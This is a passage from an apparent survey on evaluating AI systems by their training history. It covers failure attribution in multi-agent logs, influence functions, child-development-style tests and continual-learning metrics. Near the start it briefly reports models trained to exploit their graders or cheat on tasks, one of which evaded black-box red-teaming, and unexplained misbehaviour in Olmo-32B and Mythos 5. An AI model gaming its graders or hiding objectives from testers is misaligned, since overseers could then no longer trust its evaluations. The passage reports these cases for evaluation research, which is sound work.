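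The training history provides another check, because if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together. Saphra describes a language model, trained to fill in missing words, that formed a certain internal structure and immediately afterwards improved rapidly at some difficult grammar. A common cause could still explain this timing, and she accepts that causal claims require interventions. Baherwani and colleagues' transplant is one intervention that needs an earlier checkpoint.

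In research by Saphra and her co-authors, text classifiers trained with many seeds fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar examples differently. The finished models did not show whether the runs had become trapped in different regions of parameter space or whether the worse cluster was just slower and would catch up. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others did move to the better cluster. Training the finished models for longer might also have answered the question, but the checkpoints were already available.

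Her example of the neurons that respond to one class of image gives less support to the trajectory view. The finding that networks do better without these neurons helps somebody designing the next network, but a buyer of the existing network would learn nothing new from it about how well that network classifies images.

### When the history changes the verdict

Much of the evidence from single runs explains results that a test of the finished model already provides. A single prompt shows whether a Pythia model can complete a particular string, regardless of when it learned to. Similarly, knowing that the invented documents caused part of Olmo-32B's misbehaviour helps a developer prevent it next time, but doesn't change how safe the finished model is.

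A model's training history is more useful for deciding what to test. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a model that researchers trained to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers. The model withstood *black-box red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour without looking inside the model. The researchers knew the objective they had trained into it, and their own tests confirmed that it pursued that objective in new situations. Similarly, anyone who knew that Qi and colleagues' model had trained on 80 tasks open to cheating would have good reason to test it with a grader present.

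In both examples, the decisive evidence came from testing the finished model, and the earlier tests were not thorough enough. A supporter of the finished-system view can cite this in its defense. But if a test counts as thorough only when it includes every situation the history would have suggested, the view becomes true by definition and gives little guidance to a tester who doesn't have the history. Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 never included an exercise that had mixed signs of reality and simulation and no permitted solution. The company added one after the incidents.

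If no efficient test can detect a hidden property, an honest training record might be the only evidence of it. A developer who planted the property could falsify the record, so an outside examiner would need a way to check it.

The model with the planted objective comes closest to the case needed to support the trajectory view, because it passed a serious test meant to expose the objective, and knowledge of its training then reversed the initial assessment. But its developers had planted the objective themselves, so they knew what they would find in the training record. With Mythos 5, Anthropic had the training record, its own checkpoints and a known failure to look for, but still could not trace the behaviour to a single cause.

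## Experiments on tracing a failure to a component

Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, possibly because none existed. *Failure attribution* means finding which component, step or past experience caused a failure. It is easy when one broken part causes the failure and repairing that part ends it, but there may be no such part when the parts depend on one another.

### Two faults and no culprit

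Suppose an agent has a memory that retrieves facts and a planner that decides what to do with them. Both are faulty, and the agent succeeds at 20% of its tasks. An engineer replaces the memory with a working one, but success stays at 20% because the planner still makes bad plans. The engineer then puts the old memory back and replaces the planner instead. Success is again 20%, because the new planner receives wrong facts from the memory. When both parts are replaced, success rises to 90%.

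Someone testing one repair at a time would therefore conclude that neither part is at fault, even though repairing both together adds 70 percentage points, a small-scale example of cognitive synergy.

*Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, average each part's contribution over every order in which the engineer could make the repairs. Whether the engineer starts with the memory or the planner, the first repair adds nothing and the second adds 0.7, so each part's share is (0 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.35. The shares add up to the whole gain, but they do not identify a single fault, and repairing only one part would add nothing.

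In the reverse case, one part makes up for a weakness in another. A good planner might check doubtful facts from a poor memory before using them, and a good memory might supply a poor planner with plans that worked before. The table compares the success rates.

| | Both faulty | Memory repaired | Planner repaired | Both repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both parts needed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
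| Either part covers for the other | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When repairing either part is enough, the first repair adds 0.7 and the second adds nothing, so the Shapley values are again 0.35 each. They are therefore the same whether the system needs both repairs or only one. The *interaction*, the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains, distinguishes the two cases because it is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 when both repairs are needed and 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7 when either is enough.

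Breaking parts of a working system gives the opposite impression from repairing parts of a faulty one. If an agent needs two parts to succeed, breaking either one makes it fail, so each appears wholly responsible for its success. If either part is enough on its own, breaking one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.

### Repairing and removing parts

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, ran repair experiments on a photo-captioning system. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model turned them into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a reranker chose one. Nobody had a perfect version of any part, so the researchers paid online workers to correct each part's output. They fed the corrections back into the system and had workers judge the resulting captions.

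Of 1,000 captions from the original system, 57.8% were satisfactory. Correcting the detector alone raised this to 68.0%, the language model alone to 59.3%, and the reranker alone to 73.6%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Correcting all three raised the figure to 86.9%, a gain of 29.1 points. The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, so on average the parts interacted little.

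Several components could contribute to an error in a single caption. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had put it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Correcting one component's output could also make a caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the word, the language model, which rated a bear in glasses as unlikely, produced a caption about a person instead.

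This method works only if people can read and correct what passes between the parts. Inside a neural network they usually can't, so researchers often switch parts off instead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried switching parts off, a method used in neuroscience, on a machine that engineers already understood. They simulated the 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the chip could still start three video games.

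Nearly half the transistors made no difference when removed individually, and about as many stopped all three games. Some stopped only one game, but these transistors do small general jobs, such as part of an addition, and have no special connection with any game. An analyst who called them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misinterpreting correct results. People designed this chip, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same mistake happens with trained networks.

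### Naming the agent and the step

Agents built on language models leave logs that people and other models can read. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a model can read the log of a failed task and name the agent and the step at fault. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents take turns. The correct answer is the earliest *decisive* error, meaning one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

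Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before they discussed them. They judged the effect of a correction without running it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes the same practice for a later benchmark. The definition also assumes that the steps after the correction go right. If the faulty memory acts before the faulty planner, the definition attributes the failure to the memory, although repairing the memory alone would change nothing.

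The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the responsible step was right 14.2% of the time. Guessing would have found the step in 19% of the short logs and 4% of the long ones, or about 12% on average.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked five leading commercial models, which found the step in 43% to 52% of short logs and 25% to 39% of long ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the best result on the full benchmark as of late 2026, finding the agent in 72.3% of logs and the step in 52.7%. Its method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces how an error could have spread.

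The scores are not strictly comparable, partly because some studies give the model the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the step in 50.0% of short logs and 32.8% of long ones. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) compared their method with ten earlier ones under the same conditions. Theirs did best, scoring 46.7% on Who&When when it had the correct answers. On LongRCA, where runs average 156 steps and the model did not get the answers, its best score was 23.6%.

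Deng and colleagues' method reached 80.3% on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its designers made its 12,326 failures by injecting one error into a successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. These labels are more reliable because the injected error changed the outcome. But every failure then has a single local cause by design, so the benchmark cannot show how a method would handle the memory and the planner. It is also much easier than the original benchmark. When Deng and colleagues gave one model the whole log, it found the faulty step in 69.7% of the Pro runs, compared with 17.9% on the original.

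Injected errors can also be recognisable by their wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scored each step of a Pro run separately, so it could not check one step against another. It still found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one system and 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, whereas GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones. A high score on injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose natural failures.

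The same caution applies to another result from Zheng and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small language models as the models read the logs. For one model with seven billion weights, the classifier found the step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. They concluded that the model contained information that its answers did not reflect. But only the classifier had learned from labelled failures, so some of the difference may come from patterns in the labels.

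### Damage before and after learning

A fault present from the start of learning raises a further problem, because the rest of the system develops around it. Psychologists have faced this problem with developmental disorders. Some children never fully acquire an ability that some adults lose after a brain injury, but this does not necessarily mean that the same module of the brain is faulty in both.

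Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are Developmental Disorders Like Cases of Adult Brain Damage?*, argued that this conclusion depends on an assumption they called *residual normality*, that when one part of the brain develops abnormally, the other parts still develop normally. They tested this assumption with small neural networks that learned the past tenses of regular and irregular verbs.

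Researchers damaged some networks before training and others after it, for example by removing connections. The same damage could have very different effects depending on when it happened. A trained network's connections already store what it has learned, so removing some of them removes some of that learning. An untrained network can learn to manage with the connections it has. In further simulations, residual normality broke down because the initially undamaged parts of the network compensated for the damage or developed differently because of it.

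An engineer who switches off part of a trained network finds out what that network relies on now. The engineer would have to train another network without that part to see whether it was ever needed. The single-class neurons in Saphra's example turned out not to be needed.

One objection is that these networks were small and fairly uniform, which made it easy for one part to take over another's function. A brain whose regions specialise early might compensate less. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith accepted that residual normality could hold under some conditions, which they specified, but thought those conditions unlikely in many cases. Some people have lifelong trouble recognising faces yet do well on tests with other objects, which suggests that some developmental disorders are quite selective.

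A defender of the finished-system view could also say that a description of a present fault can be correct whatever caused it. A child who cannot convert letters into sounds has that problem however it arose, and a teacher can work on it directly. The simulations count against inferring the original cause from the present pattern of abilities, but they don't refute this argument.

### Tracing a failure to past experience

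Developers may also want to know which training examples led to a fault. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the system and compare the results. This takes a new training run for every example, and ordinary differences between runs can easily hide the effect of one example among millions. Researchers therefore estimate each example's effect instead.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics. If a model has learned from *n* examples, removing example *z* changes the loss on a test case *x* by approximately

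(1/*n*) · ∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, and *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. If training on *z* and training on *x* would change the weights in similar directions, removing *z* tends to make the model worse at *x*.

The formula uses only the finished model and its training data, so the estimate does not depend on when in training the model learned from *z*. This is reasonable for a simple model with a single best setting of its weights, because training reaches that setting by any route, but large networks do not have a single best setting.

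In the one-weight network, an example's effect depends on when it comes in training. The weight starts at 4, example A moves it halfway to 0, and example B moves it halfway to 10. With B alone, the weight ends at 7. If A comes before B, the weight ends at 6, so A lowers the final weight by 1. If A comes after B, the weight ends at 3.5, so A lowers it by 3.5.

Early examples can matter more when they determine which rule a learner adopts. In the two-rule learner's first stream, b, b, a, b, a, removing any one of the three b's would leave the learner with rule A instead of rule B, so all three are equally responsible for the result. In the other stream, b, a, b, a, b, removing any one b would change nothing.

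Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed adding up how much each update on an example reduced the loss on the test case at the time. In practice they approximated this sum from a few checkpoints. The method accounts for the network's state when it learned from the example, but not for how later training changed the effect. When A came first in the one-weight network, for instance, it lowered the weight by 2, and the method would miss that training on B then halved this effect.

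Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, defined influence as the effect of removing an example from a single step of a particular training run. Using an approximation, they found that examples used early and late in training influenced the final model more than those in between. This kind of influence cannot be worked out from the finished model and an unordered list of its training data, which supports the trajectory view, but only for questions of cause.

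### Controlled replacement and paired runs

Researchers can check a diagnosis by making the proposed change and running the system again. Canale and Soulis (*ReplayRCA*, 2026) did this with agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. They gave a model the log of a failed run and asked it to choose one step and a replacement action for it. They then restored the shop to its exact state before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. For comparison, they restored the same state and let the agent continue five times after its original action.

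The comparison is needed because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt. When the researchers restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the paired runs, a useless diagnosis would have gotten credit for these successes.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7's replacements raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points over the paired runs, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. These may have needed two changes at once, as with the faulty memory and planner, or the models may have missed a single change that would have worked.

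One failure, involving an email to a customer, had at least two workable repairs. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and seven of these rewrites led to success in all five continuations, against one in five for the original action. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to success in three of five continuations, against none for the original action. If an answer key had listed only one correct step, one of these repairs would have counted as wrong. A third proposal, to change a refund at step 42, reduced the number of successes from three to none.

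Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can work even if it isn't made at the earliest cause of the failure. Their method also requires researchers to restore the environment exactly, which is rarely possible once an agent has dealt with real customers. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a more limited test that keeps earlier steps fixed and changes only the information an agent receives at one decision. It accepts an explanation only if the evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones.

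The same design can test the effects of learning. An engineer could adapt Sevetlidis and Pavlidis's test of data order by replacing one batch of examples instead of changing the order. For an agent that learns by storing skills, the engineer can switch off a skill and repeat the tasks.

Engineers have to repair parts in combination to find faults that involve two parts. Testing every combination of repairs takes four versions of the system for two parts and 1,024 for ten. With ten parts, testing the original system, each repair alone and each pair of repairs takes 56 versions. That would find the faults in the memory and the planner, but it could miss a failure that needs three repairs. Smaller improvements also take more runs to detect. A rise in success from 20% to 90% takes few runs, but an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 runs of each version.

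*DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when evaluators should conclude that they cannot tell what caused a change in an agent that updates itself from experience. Evaluators would fix the old version, the permitted experience and the test tasks in advance, then test the old and updated versions on the same new tasks. They would report that attribution is impossible if test answers had leaked, if they could not match the two versions, if the agent had reused experience without permission, or if they could not separate the effect of human help from that of the update. If the comparison was sound but the agent did no better, they would report "no observed improvement". Li, Lu and colleagues have not yet tried these rules in an experiment.

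## Tests modelled on child development

Psychologists have long judged children by what they can do at each age. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the practice to 1905, when Binet and Simon published a scale with norms for each age. Piaget later divided development into four stages. In the first two years, infants learn to grasp things and search for hidden objects. They then learn to represent their experience in language and drawings. From about six they learn to reason about classes and numbers, and in adolescence about hypothetical events.

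Norms make each test result more informative. If nearly all children learn A before B, a child who can do B can probably also do A, and a child who can do B but not A needs further assessment. Some AI researchers have hoped to judge machines similarly, by the order and manner in which they acquire abilities. But the inference relies on records of many children, and no such records exist for a new kind of machine.

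Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more general reason for studying development. A general-purpose system must adapt to tasks its designers did not foresee, yet most intelligence tests measure performance at a single moment. They wanted evaluators to measure how quickly a system learns, how much it retains, and how much its knowledge helps with new tasks. They also warned that tests designed for people have severe limitations for machines, which do not share a common design.

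### The AGI Preschool and the 2012 roadmap

In *AGI Preschool*, Bugaj and Goertzel (2009) proposed that developers teach and test early AI systems in environments modelled loosely on human preschools. These systems were meant to reach human-level intelligence by developing much as a child does. The paper explained how to build these environments in online virtual worlds and discussed where "AGI preschool graduates" might go next.

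Adams and eleven colleagues, including Goertzel, described the preschool in more detail. It could be a real room with a robot or a virtual one with a simulated agent. It would have a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, objects to handle, space for ball games, and an area for acting out roles. The machine was to show the same kinds of thinking as a young child without imitating a child exactly.

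Some tasks test what the system understands. In one, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. The agent has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Other tasks test how the system learns. In one, the agent has to learn to build a pyramid of blocks faster with imitation, rewards and spoken instructions than with imitation and rewards alone. Already knowing how to build a pyramid would not help, because the test compares two rates of learning.

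The same group drew a chart with Piaget's stages on one axis and Vygotsky's ideas about social learning on the other, and placed seven scenarios on it, including the preschool, school lessons, unfamiliar video games and the coffee test. They refused to specify an order for a system to acquire its abilities. Developmental roboticists usually start with perception and movement, while researchers who work with logic often start with language and inference, so a fixed order would have favoured one approach. Leaving the order open made collaboration easier, but the group could not then evaluate a system by the order in which it learned.

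Neither proposal came with test results. Adams and colleagues left the full list of tasks and the scoring to later work, and suggested only a rough scale, on which a system that did well on tasks covering half of their list of human abilities, in several scenarios, could claim "very substantial progress". They acknowledged that a developer could pass a long list of tasks by joining many specialised programs together, and hoped that broad tasks involving learning would make this harder. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues returned to the preschool idea in *PERI.2 Goes to PreSchool and Beyond, in Search of AGI* (2023).

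### Infant experiments for machines

Machine Common Sense, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, aimed to build models that mimic how children understand objects, agents and places (DARPA, 2022). Some teams built the systems and others tested them. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, by Moore, Oakes and colleagues, describes the work of one testing team.

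Many infant experiments rely on surprise. Babies look longer at events that violate their expectations, so experimenters can find out what they expect without using language. For machines, the evaluators replaced looking time with a signal. Each system watched short simulated videos and labelled each one plausible or implausible. One task tested whether a system expects a moving object to follow a continuous path:

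1. Two screens stand in a room. They rise to show that there is nothing behind them, then come down again.
2. An object moves across the room and passes behind the first screen.
3. In a plausible video, the object appears in the gap between the screens, passes behind the second one and leaves the room. In an implausible video, it never appears in the gap but still comes out from behind the second screen.
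4. The system labels the video.

Half of the videos had no screens, and in the implausible videos among these, the object vanished in full view and reappeared further along its path. The object moved straight across, moved across while getting nearer or further away, or flew in on an arc. Half of the videos used an object that had appeared in the system's training. These variations give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of video, and the evaluators made fifty sets with different walls, floors and other surface details.

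The evaluators compared kinds of video that differed in one respect, to find out what made the task hard, rather than ranking the systems by total score. They also limited how closely developers could train for the test by supplying a program that generated only plausible practice videos and left out some of the shapes and movements used in the test. Systems trained on these videos were in a similar position to infants, who come to the laboratory with experience of the world but not of the experiment.

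On average, the systems judged plausible videos more accurately when no screens hid the object, and did better with straight movement than with arcs. Some systems handled unfamiliar objects better than others did. All of them were more likely to call a plausible video implausible than the reverse. This bias makes some high scores misleading, since a system that called every video implausible would get all the implausible ones right but score only 50% overall. The evaluators measured the bias with videos in which almost nothing happened. Moore and colleagues published these patterns but no overall scores, so their results show the systems' weaknesses but not how close any system came to an infant's performance.

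*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), tested reasoning about people's goals and preferences. It found that the deep-learning models of the time did not reason about agents as infants do.

These tests come from research on development, but each one examines a system only at a single moment unless somebody repeats it at several checkpoints. Repetition could be informative because infants' responses change with age. *SEDRo* (2020), which presents a simulated world for developmental robots, gives the example of a rod that moves behind a box with both ends showing. Babies under three months perceive two rods. After four months they perceive one, and are surprised if the box is removed to reveal two. A robot that perceived one rod from the start would pass the later test without having developed as a baby does.

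### Exploring first and facing the goals later

In *Autonomous discovery of the goal space to learn a parameterized skill*, Cartoni and Baldassarre (2018) designed a test that does not need a timetable of human development. An agent first explores its surroundings without any goals from the experimenter. The experimenter then picks goals at random from all those achievable there, and the score is the proportion the agent reaches.

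The design became the basis of a robot competition. Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-2019*, report that 75 people or teams signed up for the first edition, six reached the final, and the task proved very hard. A later benchmark, described by Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-X*, uses a simulated arm at a table. The arm explores for 15 million steps, or about 21 hours of simulated time, without rewards, tasks or guidance. It then faces 50 goals. For each one, it sees a picture of where the objects should be and has 50 seconds to put them there. The score for an object is

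*e*^(−*cd*)

where *d* is its final distance from the goal, and *c* is set so that a distance of 10 cm scores 0.25. An object exactly in place scores 1, and one 5 cm away scores 0.5.

With one object on the table, a robot that planned with what it had learned from camera images averaged 0.222 in the test phase, against 0.021 for one that acted at random. Both used a ready-made sweeping movement. When the robot had to control its joints directly, the planning version averaged only 0.139, against 0.038 for random actions. Much of the 0.222 therefore came from the designers' choice of movement, a built-in advantage of the kind Chollet counts as a prior.

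The test measures accumulated knowledge, because the robot has to reach goals that nobody specified while it was learning. It also measures the learning process, because the robot starts without skills, chooses its own experience, and has too little time in the test phase to learn much more. Whatever it knows about the objects therefore comes from its exploration. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) write in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* that this allows a fair comparison between agents that set themselves different tasks, provided the final goals represent everything possible in the environment.

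A low score, however, could mean either that the robot had explored badly or that it made poor use of good experience. The robot planned by linking actions it remembered, and it needed a threshold for treating two positions as the same. In one version, changing only this threshold moved the score between 0.040 and 0.212. The exploration log helps to tell poor exploration from poor use of experience, since it records that only about one action in six moved the object by more than a centimetre.

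The score also does not show how learning progressed. Cartoni and colleagues found that their robots already had good control after 2,000 of the 15,000 exploratory actions, which a single test at the end would not reveal. Sigaud and colleagues add that the test does not show whether an agent would keep learning indefinitely. To check this, they suggest counting the new goals it discovers or masters over its lifetime and seeing whether the count levels off.

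### A cognitive age

Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, returned to age-based norms, using data on children's development to design tests of an AI system's "cognitive age". Eight of the tasks, including packing a suitcase, tidying a desk and solving puzzles, call for the skills of a five- or six-year-old. They take place in a virtual home with furniture, appliances and simulated family members, and people can attempt them with a virtual-reality headset.

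The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen and Doubao extra modules for seeing and acting in the home, then ran each task 10 to 15 times. Newer models have long since overtaken all four. On simpler tasks, such as understanding what a button does, the models came close to 30 points out of 100, which the researchers treated as baseline competence. They did better on tasks that depended mainly on language, such as choosing a gift, and did badly at puzzles and cleaning a room. GPT-4o led on five of the eight tasks.

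Some of the failures may have come from the added modules rather than the models. The uneven results also make it hard to interpret an age assigned to a model. Children's abilities tend to develop together, so people can use a child's age to guess at skills nobody has tested. The same guess would be unsafe for a model that chooses gifts sensibly but cannot tidy a room. Goertzel made a related point about an earlier test from the same research programme, telling Mindplex in *The Tong test for AGI* that it looked reasonable as a test of human-like AGI but not of AGI in general.

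### Whether language models learn in the same order as children

Researchers can also compare the learning itself, and vocabulary is a convenient subject because parents have recorded which words their children say at each age. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed repeated reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word are

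*k* · *t*^*κ*

where *t* is the child's age and *k* depends on the child and the word. If *κ* is 1, every month of experience counts equally. If it is larger, later months count for more. The estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Between the ages of 20 and 22 months, a value of 1 would raise the odds by 10%, whereas a value of 10.6 almost triples them.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a child hears by age three. For each word, he measured how quickly the models' predictions improved with more data. The equivalent of *κ* was about 1, both across checkpoints of a single run and across separate models trained on increasing amounts of speech. The models got steady proportional returns from new data, while the children became better at learning.

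Parents' reports partly reflect how talkative a child is, and Frank's evidence is statistical rather than experimental. But the difference between the estimates is very large, and a vocabulary test at a single point in time would not reveal it. A child and a model that knew the same words would still differ in how much experience they needed to learn the next one. A tester could measure this by teaching new words to both, without knowing their histories.

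*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that the order in which models learn words does not help predict when children learn each word, once the word's frequency, concreteness and grammatical class are known. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) reports that, for Spanish, how unlikely a word is according to a language model helps predict how adults read it, but adds almost nothing to predictions of when children learn nouns.

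*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite view and describes "striking parallels" between models and children. One of its examples is that models write more complex language when asked to play older children. This is evidence about what a finished model knows about children, not about how it learned. For its other main example, which is more relevant, the review says that models in training develop simple features of language before higher-level ones, as the brain does. But models could share this broad sequence with children and still learn individual words in a different order and at a different rate.

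The order in which a learner acquires skills also depends on what it hears or reads. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) reports that models trained on speech to children learned verb meanings well before grammar, while models trained on written text learned the two closer together. An unusual order may therefore reflect unusual data rather than a fault in the learning mechanism. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that a child-like curriculum, with training text arranged by hand from simple to complex, does not consistently improve a model's performance.

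### Early learning and late tests

Stefik and Price want developers to build systems that learn as children do, and their argument also applies to testing. A child who can already stand learns to walk by noticing that moving one leg forward prevents a fall. They object that mainstream developers aim for adult abilities without building up to them.

If later skills depend on earlier ones, a failure in a late skill may come from a fault in something the system learned much earlier. Patching the late skill would leave that fault in place, where it could affect other skills, and patching the early skill could disturb everything built on it. Ordinary test cases show that a skill has failed but not at which stage the fault arose. Tests at each stage could catch an early fault before the system learns other skills that depend on the faulty one.

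Stefik and Price describe a program that captioned a photograph of a bronze statue "A man riding a horse down a street next to a building". They think people find this funny because they have played with toy animals and seen statues in public squares, experience the program lacked. A test with photographs of statues would also have exposed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to include them. Evidence for the developmental alternative is limited, since Stefik and Price say the systems built so far have not surpassed children younger than toddlers.

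### Different routes and different abilities

A machine does not have to acquire skills in the same order as a child. Language models could write fluently before they could tidy a simulated desk, which does not mean their writing was defective. Judging them by a child's timetable would penalise a harmless difference.

One reply is that some sequences follow from the tasks themselves. Neither a baby nor a robot can fetch a hidden object without keeping track of where it went. Tests of order are better justified when they check only dependencies like this. Developers could also establish norms for their own kind of machine by following many training runs, as Binet and Simon did with children, and use them to spot unusual runs. But Pythia models trained with different seeds learned the same skill at widely different times, so useful norms might need many runs, and they would be out of date once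 the design or data changed. The two-phase robot test avoids the problem because it does not prescribe an order.

The other objection is that a child and a machine can pass the same test with different abilities, even without the deliberate faking that worried Goertzel. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) describes how researchers turned infant experiments into written questions for the language model LaMDA. One question was whether a car still existed after it drove behind a curtain. A baby has to follow the car by eye and remember it, while a language model can answer from what it has read about cars and curtains.

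*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 talk by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, describes how her group gave people and AI models puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When they answered correctly, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. For their other correct answers, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples by accident.

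Psychologists deal with this through control experiments. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907, Oscar Pfungst showed that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when it could not see the questioner's face, because it had been reading people's expressions. Moore and colleagues' comparisons between kinds of video serve the same purpose. They also planned to test the same concept in two ways, by asking a system to judge a video and by having it fetch a hidden reward. Children's results can differ between these two kinds of test. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a solid obstacle, yet two-year-olds reach for the object as if the obstacle were not there.

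Controls can rule out only the explanations that somebody has thought of, and even in infant research, finding an alternative explanation can take years. In 2007 researchers reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 another group found that the babies might simply have liked seeing the climbing puppet bounce at the top. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper. A preference for helpful agents was also one of the infant concepts that Machine Common Sense set out to test in machines.

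## Benchmarks that follow an agent through a sequence of tasks

Several benchmarks follow an AI agent through a series of tasks and use checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent, to record how learning each task affects its performance on the others. Researchers can test a copy without adding to the agent's experience, and they can go back to test earlier versions. Psychologists can't do this with babies, who gain a little experience from each test and can't be tested again as they were last month.

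Most agents in the recent benchmarks learn by writing notes rather than by changing their weights. The notes form an *external learning state*, which can hold memories, skills or rules. For example, an agent might keep a full record of every task it has done, or a page of advice to itself that it revises after each task.

### Transfer and forgetting

The basic record is the *performance matrix*, which researchers usually credit to a 2017 paper by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. Each row stands for a moment in the agent's life and each column for a task. The entry *a*(*i*, *j*) is the agent's score on task *j* after it has learned tasks 1 to *i*. An imaginary agent that learns three tasks might have this matrix:

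| After learning | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1 | 0.80 | | |
| Task 2 | 0.88 | 0.85 | |
| Task 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The diagonal shows the agent's score on each task just after learning it: 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The bottom row gives its final scores, which average 0.70. An ordinary test of the finished agent would produce only the bottom row.

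*Backward transfer* is the effect of later learning on performance at earlier tasks. Cai, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*, define it as

average over *j* < *T* of [ *a*(*T*, *j*) − *a*(*j*, *j*) ]

where *T* is the number of tasks. The agent's score fell by 0.30 on task 1 and by 0.15 on task 2, so its backward transfer is −0.225.

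*Forgetting* compares the final score on each earlier task with the best score the agent ever had on it. Learning task 2 raised this agent's score on task 1 to 0.88, but the score later fell. Its forgetting is therefore (0.38 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.265. A tester who skipped the middle row would have missed the peak. Gains on one task offset losses on another in backward transfer, but not in forgetting. If an agent gains 0.20 on one old task and loses 0.20 on another, its backward transfer is zero, but its forgetting is 0.10.

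*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on performance on a later task. Cai and colleagues compare the agent's score on each new task with that of an agent with no earlier experience. If inexperienced agents score 0.75 on task 2 and 0.70 on task 3, this agent's forward transfer is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. The earlier tasks help it learn new ones, although it also loses much of what it knew.

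Suppose a second agent scored 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 just after learning the three tasks, never did better, and has the same scores at the end. Its final average is also 0.70, but it has forgotten nothing. The first agent should protect what it has learned, while the second should learn more in the first place. The first agent's 0.90 on task 3 will probably fall when it learns a fourth task, as its earlier scores did, whereas the second agent's scores have held so far.

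None of this matters to somebody who needs only those three tasks if both agents stop learning today. It matters a great deal if the agents will keep learning in use, because then there is no finished system to test. A tester who prefers to evaluate finished systems could give copies of both agents a fourth task and test them again. That would work, but it means following a learning trajectory that starts at task 3.

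### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines

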